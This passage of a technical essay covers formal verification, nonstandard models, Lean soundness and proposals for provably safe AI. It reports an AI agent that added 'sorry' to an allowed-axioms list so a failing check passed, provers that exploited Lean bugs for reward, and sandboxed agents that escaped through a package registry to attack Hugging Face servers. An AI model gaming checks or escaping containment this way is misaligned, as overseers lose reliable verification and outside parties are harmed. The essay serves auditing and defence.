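The counterexample exists only because the tool's axioms, unlike PA's, do not include induction for every formula. The tool cannot include every induction axiom, because there are infinitely many and each one can slow the solver down.

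### Why "reachable" has no exact definition

To verify programs that use linked lists, we need to express that following the links from one node eventually leads to another. No first-order axioms can express exactly this if they allow lists of every finite length. This follows from the same compactness argument that gives PA a model with infinite numbers. If we add reach(a, b) to the axioms, along with "b is not 0 links after a", "b is not 1 link after a", and so on, the result still has a model, in which reach(a, b) is true but no finite number of links leads from a to b.

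Tools therefore define reach(x, y) recursively. It is true if x = y, or if x links to some node u and reach(u, y) is true. Real reachability is the smallest relation that satisfies this definition, called the least fixpoint. Other relations also satisfy it, and first-order logic cannot require a relation to be the smallest.

Elad, Murali and Shoham (2025), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, show how this blocks an obvious proof. The property to prove is that if a list leads from a to c, and c links to a new node b, then a list leads from a to b. In one model, a links to node 0, node 0 to node 1, node 1 to node 2, and so on without end, while c and b are outside this chain. We can declare that a and all the numbered nodes reach c, and that none of them reaches b. Each node then "reaches" c because the next one does, much as each agent in the button story relies on the next. This model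 satisfies the definition at every node, but the property is false in it because a reaches c and not b.

The proof needs induction on the length of the list. If a = c, the property is clear. If a links to u, and the property is true for the list from u to c, then u reaches b and so a does too. A verifier that only swaps "reach" and its definition can check both steps but cannot combine them into a proof for lists of every length.

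Many tools for separation logic, a popular logic for programs that use pointers, make such replacements. Elad and colleagues prove that for formulas without quantifiers or arithmetic, this method proves exactly the statements that are true in all models of the definitions, including the infinite ones. So if it fails to prove a true statement of this kind, that statement is false in some unintended model.

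### Finding the infinite counterexample

An engineer who could see the endless chain would know that the proof needs induction. *An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack* introduces FEST, a tool that finds such chains and describes them finitely. For the Echo Machine, FEST uses one node for the start round and a "summary node" for all the others, which it labels with the integers 0, −1, −2 and so on. The rounds follow the order of their labels, and the round before x is x − 1.

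To check that such a description satisfies a formula, FEST translates the formula into a statement about the addition and order of integers. An algorithm can determine whether any such statement is true. FEST encodes a family of descriptions in a single statement and uses a solver to find one that satisfies the formula, rather than trying each description separately.

Elad and colleagues tested FEST on 21 problems about protocols and linked lists. It found an infinite counterexample for every one, taking from less than a tenth of a second to just over two minutes. The solvers Z3 and cvc5 and the theorem prover Vampire solved none of them. The problems included five variants of Paxos, a protocol that lets computers agree on a value even if some fail. The usual invariant for Paxos fails in its natural first-order form because of an infinite chain of rounds, much like the one in the Echo Machine.

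FEST can also find nonstandard numbers. The basic axioms for successor and addition do not imply x + y = y + x without induction. When its users supplied two extra expressions to build with, FEST took about five seconds to find a nonstandard model in which this equation fails.

*Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) presents an earlier method that gives the engineer finite models of increasing size, which can suggest an infinite one. FEST shows the infinite model itself, but its form of description can't represent some infinite models. No tool could find a counterexample for every unprovable formula, because combining such a tool with a search for proofs would give a way to decide whether any first-order formula is provable, which is impossible.

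The 2025 study of separation logic applied FEST to more than 700 problems, with a 30-second limit for each. The tool found infinite counterexamples for 89 of the 96 list problems that needed induction. On harder problems that needed separate lemmas, it found them for 38 of the 82 problems without integers and 26 of the 218 with integers. Typical counterexamples were lists that never reach their end and trees with one endless branch.

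### Supplying the missing induction

*Axe ’Em* (Elad and Shoham, 2024) automates the next step with a tool that adds axioms of the form "if some element has property F, then there is a least element with property F." These axioms are true for every F if the order is well-founded, meaning it has no infinite descending chain. The tool can get suitable properties from the counterexample's summary nodes or try all simple combinations.

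Some proofs also need a greatest element. In one variant of Paxos, a value can be justified by a later round instead of an earlier one, so the counterexample is an endless ascending chain of rounds. The tool excludes it by assuming only finitely many rounds. This assumption is legitimate for a claim that something never happens, because any violation would occur after finitely many steps, by which point the protocol has used only finitely many rounds.

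The tool completed 15 of 20 proofs. This table compares its times on some of the problems with the time FEST needed to find a counterexample. Where both ways of choosing axioms worked, the table gives the faster time.

| Problem | Seconds to find an infinite counterexample | Seconds to find axioms and complete the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Echo Machine | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Leader election in a ring | 0.08 | 0.15 |
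| Leader election in a line | 1.6 | 24 |
| Sorted list | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Length of a list | 0.09 | 23 |
| Paxos | 80 | Not solved |

The five failures were all full versions of Paxos. For the main version, Elad and Shoham checked by hand that the tool's axiom implies the protocol's safety. The solver still could not finish, because it could not find which rounds and values to apply the axioms to. It finished a simplified version in less than a second.

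Another approach is to look for lemmas that can be proved by induction. *Synthesizing Inductive Lemmas for Reasoning with First-Order Logic with Least Fixpoints* (Murali, Pena and colleagues, 2020) does this with an algorithm called FOSSIL. The user describes the kinds of formulas that may serve as lemmas, and FOSSIL proposes candidates. For example, a lemma might state that every node that starts a proper list, meaning one that reaches its end, has property F. To prove it, FOSSIL shows that the end has F, and that a node has F if the next node has F and starts a proper list. Both checks need only first-order logic, and FOSSIL uses only lemmas it has proved.

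FOSSIL uses finite models to guide its search for lemmas. One kind of model shows why the theorem does not yet follow, so the next lemma must exclude that model. Another kind shows that a proposed lemma is false. A third shows only that the proposed lemma's induction step has no proof yet. FOSSIL eventually finds a proof if some lemmas of the permitted kinds prove the theorem and each can be proved without the others. It has no such guarantee when one lemma depends on another, although it succeeded on all of its developers' test problems. If no suitable lemmas exist, it can search forever.

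### Restricting the language

The verification tool Ivy instead uses EPR, a fragment of first-order logic in which infinite counterexamples cannot block a proof. In EPR, statements of the form "for every x there is a y" may not lead from one kind of object back to the same kind, as the Echo Machine's second invariant does when it leads from a round to an earlier round. Any EPR formula that has a model also has a finite one of limited size, so an algorithm can always determine whether an invariant is preserved.

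The drawback is that engineers have to fit their systems into EPR. Oded Padon and others verified Paxos this way in 2017, but they had to rewrite both the protocol and its invariant. Elad, Padon and Shoham found a larger decidable fragment that allows one ordered kind of object, such as rounds, to lead back to itself. It covers the Echo Machine but only one other of their 21 problems.

The same obstacle arises in other kinds of proof. *Implicit Rankings for Verifying Liveness Properties in First-Order Logic* (2024) deals with proving that something eventually happens. Its proofs for protocols by Dijkstra and Ghosh use induction axioms to remove infinite counterexamples. The natural descriptions of these protocols fell outside EPR, and the solver timed out on the harder questions until the researchers replaced some functions with simpler symbols. *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties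 in First-Order Logic* (2024) uses induction on the number of processes instead of on time, by showing that a smaller system can imitate a larger one. This can work even when no first-order formula expresses a suitable invariant.

### When the added axiom is false

Counterexamples that contain infinite numbers create extra work, but they do not make a verifier unsafe. As with Hoare's rules, the extra models can prevent a proof, but whatever the verifier proves from true axioms is still true.

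This protection disappears if someone removes a counterexample by adding a false axiom. An engineer tired of seeing "unknown" might do this, and so might an AI system whose task is to make the verifier accept a program. For the Echo Machine, the axiom "every echoed value was echoed in the start round" removes the endless chain just as well as induction does. The axiom is true of the correct machine, but it becomes false if a later version has a bug that lets it echo any value in later rounds. The verifier would still prove that all echoed values are the same, because it ignores every state that violates the axiom.

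That claim has the form "it never does X", and a consistent theory cannot prove a false claim of this form if it can derive the steps of the program's runs. Here the axiom contradicts a short run of the faulty machine. The solver misses the contradiction because it checks only single steps, not runs from the beginning, but an ordinary test could reveal it.

A false axiom about what eventually happens can pass every test. To prove that a loop ends, verifiers commonly require a rank, a natural number that gets smaller with each pass. Suppose a program follows links until it reaches the end of a list, but another process keeps adding nodes, so it never gets there. The engineer adds the axiom that every node has a higher rank than the next one. This axiom is false because natural numbers cannot decrease forever, but it is consistent because the nodes could have the infinite ranks c, c − 1, c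 − 2 and so on in a nonstandard model. The solver therefore never finds a contradiction, and the verifier wrongly reports that the loop ends.

An axiom that is safe in one proof may not hold in another. Assuming finitely many rounds is harmless when proving that Paxos never chooses two values. But suppose a protocol starts a new round whenever a round ends without a decision. If we assume that a run has finitely many rounds, we can prove that the protocol eventually decides, even if it can actually run forever without deciding.

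Elad and Shoham's tool reduces this risk because it adds only instances of induction, not arbitrary axioms. But it relies on the user to specify which order is well-founded or finite. A user who wrongly declared the growing list finite would make the same mistake as the engineer who invented the ranks.

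## Proof assistants, machine-written proofs and claims of provably safe AI

Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are proof assistants, like HOL4. The engineer's false axiom about ranks would lead to a contradiction in any of them, because they have induction for every property they can express. Lean, for example, can prove that some node in the endless list has the lowest rank, but the axiom implies that the next node's rank is even lower.

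Proof assistants can still accept false results, and in 2026 people and AI systems found several new ways to make this happen. Most of them lead to contradictions, but some allow a failure that is harder to notice, like that of a theory such as T*.

### What the systems assume

Lean and Rocq are based on type theory, in which every object has a type, and a proof is an object whose type is the statement it proves. Rocq's logic does not include "A or not A" by default. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) reports that type theory of this kind proves the set theory ZF consistent when that principle is added. Isabelle's main logic is higher-order logic, which HOL4 also uses, and ZFC can prove that higher-order logic is sound.

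Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC is consistent with any finite number of strongly inaccessible cardinals. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) point out that consistency is not enough reason to believe Lean's theorems. If ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), which proves the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent. Their example is a hypothetical Lean proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. This claim has the same form as "it answers every request", so a theory that is merely consistent could prove it even if it were false.

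Bresolin and Mamino therefore prove the stronger result that Lean and this set theory have exactly the same theorems about numbers and sets of numbers. Any finite part of either system has a model that can be built in the other, and the model's natural numbers correspond to those of the system it is built in. So anyone who accepts the set theory's axioms as true can accept Lean's theorems about which programs halt.

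Lean is strong enough to prove that PA is sound:

1. Lean's type of natural numbers, Nat, lets us define what it means for an arithmetical sentence to be true.
2. PA's axioms are true of Nat. Its induction axioms are special cases of Lean's own induction.
3. The rules of logic lead only from truths to truths, so all of PA's theorems are true. In particular, PA is Σ1-sound.

Lean cannot prove its own logic sound by defining truth and showing that all its theorems are true, because by Tarski's theorem it cannot define truth for all its own sentences. Löb's theorem, which Bailitis (2024) machine-checked in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*, rules out any other way for Lean to prove its own soundness, if Lean is consistent. A set theory with large enough cardinals can prove that Lean's arithmetical theorems are true, but then we have to trust that theory.

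Lean's strong form of induction does not exclude infinite numbers either. If Lean's logic is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the axiom "some number codes a proof of a contradiction in Lean's logic". The extended theory has models of the kind Henkin described, in which Nat contains infinite numbers but obeys induction for every set in the model. Higher-order logic has such models for the same reason. As with Hoare's rules, these models are harmless as long as the axioms are true of the ordinary numbers.

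### Axioms, compiled code and kernel bugs

Lean lets users declare any sentence an axiom. If a user adds the axiom that a search for a contradiction in Lean's logic will halt, the result is Lean's counterpart of T*, a consistent theory with a false theorem.

A more common problem is "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning in place of any missing proof. Anyone who uses it without restriction can prove any statement. But a proof that uses it only for the claim that a particular program halts has in effect assumed that claim. The assumption may be false and still not lead to a contradiction.

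*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an incident in a large machine-written proof in quantum complexity theory. The project checked each main theorem against a list of the axioms it was allowed to use. When an unfinished proof made this check fail, an AI agent added "sorry" to the list. An audit detected the change after 14 minutes, and a later revision restored the list and supplied the missing proof.

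Compiled evaluation is another weak point. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, can settle a finite calculation by working through the definitions, but this is slow. A faster option runs the calculation as compiled code and adds the answer as an axiom. If the compiled code does not match the definitions, the kernel can in principle derive the opposite answer, which contradicts the axiom. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that such mismatches have produced proofs of False, the statement Lean uses for a contradiction. However, if the kernel's own calculation would take too long, people may never find the contradiction.

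Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying its usual check marks next to a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The trick exploited a mismatch between the definition of a function that cuts up strings and the function's behavior when run. It did not involve a kernel bug, and Lean's developers fixed the mismatch.

The kernel has had bugs too. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if we keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted. A disproof implies that some number never reaches 1, which no finite calculation could refute.

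Leonardo de Moura, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains that the Lean kernel failed to check one part of a type definition. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, also accepted Kumar's proof because of an unrelated bug. Three days after Kumar published the proof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after his report. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that other systems, including Isabelle, have had similar problems.

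A kernel bug of this kind is worse in one respect than a false axiom like ¬Con(PA), because a checker that accepts False can accept any claim, whereas a consistent theory proves no false "never" claims. But anyone who finds the proof of False knows that something is wrong, and T* has no such proof.

### True theorems about the wrong thing

A correct proof from true axioms can still mislead if the definitions are wrong. Lean functions must return a value for every input, so a function that is normally undefined for some inputs returns a default value for them. *ProofVMM* (2026), an audit method for Lean proofs, gives the example of an empty set, whose lower bound is 0.

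Suppose an engineer uses this function to define a program's pressing time as the least n such that the program presses its shutdown button at step n. Suppose also that the program presses the button only if it finds a contradiction in PA. Lean proves that PA is consistent, so it proves that the program never presses the button and that its pressing time is therefore 0. The theorem that the pressing time is less than 1000 follows. It is true and involves no infinite numbers, but a reader would probably take it to mean that the program presses the button within 1000 steps.

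Definitions can also reintroduce nonstandard numbers. Bresolin and Mamino mention that Lean can build a model of ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC). Lean can then prove that, in this model, a search for a contradiction in ZFC halts. The theorem is true of the model's numbers, some of which are infinite, but it is not about Nat. If a specification used the model's numbers to count a computer's steps, a sound proof assistant could certify that an endless program halts.

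A proof about a program also leaves out the software the program runs on. *log who watches the watchers*, a post on the blog kirancodes, describes a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could make a program write past the end of its memory buffer, even if the program's compression code had been proved correct.

### Checking the checker

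The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for proofs that may be deliberately misleading, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. One command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used in imported libraries. Normally there are at most three: a form of the axiom of choice, a rule that equivalent statements are equal, and a rule for grouping objects into classes. Unfinished proofs, compiled evaluation, and added axioms such as "this search halts" show up as extra entries.

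The list does not include assumptions that are part of the theorem itself. A theorem such as "If this search halts, the system is safe" may need no unusual axioms, but it does not establish safety if the search runs forever. The quantum complexity project openly stated one unproved classical result as an assumption of this kind. Readers therefore have to check the theorem's statement as well as its axioms.

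A tool called comparator protects against proofs that tamper with Lean or with the statement. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file and specifies which axioms to allow. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, and runs the exported proof through the kernel outside the sandbox. It then checks that the theorem matches the one in the trusted file. Users can add nanoda as a second checker.

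The table shows how these safeguards performed against five bugs described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). All five allowed a proof of False, but only from deliberately constructed input.

| Fixed in | Flaw | Effect of other checks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (July) | A malicious program running alongside the kernel could trick it | Comparator was unaffected |
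| 4.32.2 (July) | The kernel did not check part of some type definitions | Comparator alone missed it; nanoda did not share the flaw |
| 4.34.0 (September) | The kernel's answers could depend on earlier queries | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
| 4.34.0 (September) | The kernel skipped a check on some expressions it could not classify | Nanoda had the same flaw; another checker, lean4lean, probably did not |
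| 4.34.0 (September) | A counter used to manage memory could overflow | Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

An OpenAI researcher reported the last three after using the company's internal models to look for flaws. Using more checkers makes it harder for one invalid proof to pass all of them, but new checkers have their own bugs. In November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena was testing 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one of the proofs, although the official kernel rejected all 97.

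Another safeguard is to prove the checker correct. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) did this for parts of a Lean checker written in Lean, and found a soundness bug in the process. "This checker never accepts an invalid proof" is a Π1 sentence, so a proof of it is reliable if Lean's logic is consistent. But some checker has to verify that proof, and a bug in that checker might make it accept the proof by mistake. The argument that Lean's logic is sound existed only on paper as of January 2026, according to POPL's *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026).

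None of these safeguards can test whether an added axiom is true. If T*'s axiom is on the list of allowed axioms, every correct checker will accept valid proofs that use it.

### Deadlines and extracted programs

A proved deadline removes the need for Σ1-soundness, as it did with the shutdown button. The deadline can also be a formula, such as n² steps for an input of size n. The definition of "steps" still has to be right, as the pressing-time example shows.

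Limits on size help in a similar way. Lean (2026) presents a theorem that compressing and then decompressing data with a compression library returns the original if the data are no larger than a stated maximum. A machine can check this for any particular data, so the theorem is a Π1 sentence.

We can also extract a program from a proof and run it. As Bailitis explains, functions in Rocq may call themselves only on smaller parts of their input, which guarantees that they finish. A search that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until a number passes some check doesn't follow this rule, but Rocq allows it if the user proves that some number passes. When Rocq turns the function into an ordinary program, it deletes the proof and keeps the search.

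If the proof relied on ¬Con(PA) and the search is for a contradiction in PA, the extracted program will search forever. Extraction therefore does not guarantee that a program halts, but it can limit the damage from a false axiom. An agent that waits for the program's output before acting will wait forever, while an agent that acts on the theorem may rely on a shutdown that never happens.

If a Rocq proof that some number passes the check uses no added axioms, simplifying the proof eventually produces such a number, although this may take far too long in practice.

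### Machine-written proofs in 2026

Machine-written mathematics grew quickly in 2026. Kang and Kim report in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026) that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and in October published roughly 720 manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs. In November, Lean's developers published a Lean verification of the Riemann hypothesis. *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking* (2026) repeats the check on a different type of processor and cites several other independent checks.

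The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, so a Lean proof of it would establish that it is true as long as Lean's logic is consistent, the checkers work and the definitions are right. A Lean proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 would need more than consistency to establish its conclusion, as Bresolin and Mamino's example shows.

The statements of such results are much easier to read than their proofs. For ten earlier results by OpenAI, published in August, a file lists 12 main theorems and the axioms each one uses. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader can check the translation into Lean by reading those 12 statements instead of 249 pages. At the time, the file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed".

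*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines a version of these proofs that specifies Lean 4.32.0, which predates both July fixes. This alone is little reason to doubt the results, since an exploit would need deliberately constructed input, but it is a good reason to recheck them with a newer version of Lean.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* found that at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs depended on a bug in one of Lean's commands, and warns that models trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that earns reward. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) listed the axioms behind every successful proof by three other prover setups and found that none of the proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B was unfinished.

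An AI can also pass the kernel's check by changing the question, as *FVSpec* (2026) puts it, for example by adding an axiom or altering a theorem's assumptions. *ProofVMM* describes a submission with 21 correct theorems, none of which helped prove the main claim, which remained open. These audits found unfinished proofs, software exploits and poorly chosen statements, but no consistent but false axiom about halting, which is some evidence that this failure is rare in practice. Listing a proof's axioms would also expose it easily, unless someone had allowed the false axiom in advance.

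### Proposals for provably safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that powerful AI should have to meet formal requirements with mathematical certainty. They expected AI to make the necessary proofs feasible. David Dalrymple and co-authors set out a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model.

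Many of the properties such a system might guarantee are "never" claims, such as that a DNA synthesizer never produces a listed pathogen or that a chip never runs unauthorized code. If a theory is consistent, its proofs of these claims are reliable. "The AI shuts down whenever we tell it to" is Π2 if there is no deadline, so a theory must be Σ1-sound to prove it reliably. With a deadline of one minute, it becomes another "never" claim, that the AI is never still running a minute after the command.

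Guarantees about probability can also be Π1 or Π2. Suppose a program can calculate the model's probabilities. "The chance of disaster by step n is at most one in a million, for every n" is then Π1. "The AI finishes its task with probability at least 0.99" is Π2, because it means that for any positive margin, there is a step by which the chance of having finished is greater than 0.99 minus that margin. A theory like T* could prove the second claim for an AI that never finishes its task.

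The main objection to these proposals concerns the accuracy of models and has little to do with logic. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about mathematical models, and that we cannot model biology, human behavior or physical machines accurately enough for strong guarantees. Defenders can reply that a model only has to allow for everything that could happen, not predict exactly what will. In Kang and Kim's precise version of this condition, a proof about a model covers a real system only if the model can do everything the system can.

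The OpenAI incident of July 2026 shows how hard it is to meet this condition. OpenAI had switched off production safeguards to test how well agents could exploit software, and had put the agents in an isolated environment. The environment's only internet access was a limited connection through a registry for downloading software packages. The agents escaped through the registry, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face and ran code on dozens of its servers.

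OpenAI had tested the environment but had not proved it secure. Kang and Kim argue that a proof might not have helped. In its tests, OpenAI had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents could also make it send requests of its own. A proof based on the same assumption could have been correct, and the agents would still have escaped.

More testing would not have provided certainty either. Kang and Kim prove that any automatic search for exploits that always stops will miss exploits in infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the AI guiding it. They conclude that developers should design systems for agents so that the systems can be proved safe before deployment, and then pay attention to what the proof leaves out.

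The critics seem right that the gap between the model and the real world is the larger problem. Standard axioms have held up under long study, Lean can list any axioms added to them, and most of the proposed guarantees are "never" claims or can be turned into them by adding a deadline. A model of the real world needs many new assumptions for each system, and no proof checker can test them.

These assumptions are also where an unnoticed logical failure is most likely. Suppose a model includes the assumption that the network eventually delivers every message, and a verifier uses it to prove that an AI eventually obeys every shutdown command. If one command is lost for good, the assumption is false, but no finite record of the network's behavior can refute it, because the command might still arrive. If the assumption were instead that every message arrives within ten seconds, the first late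 message would show engineers that the guarantee no longer holds.
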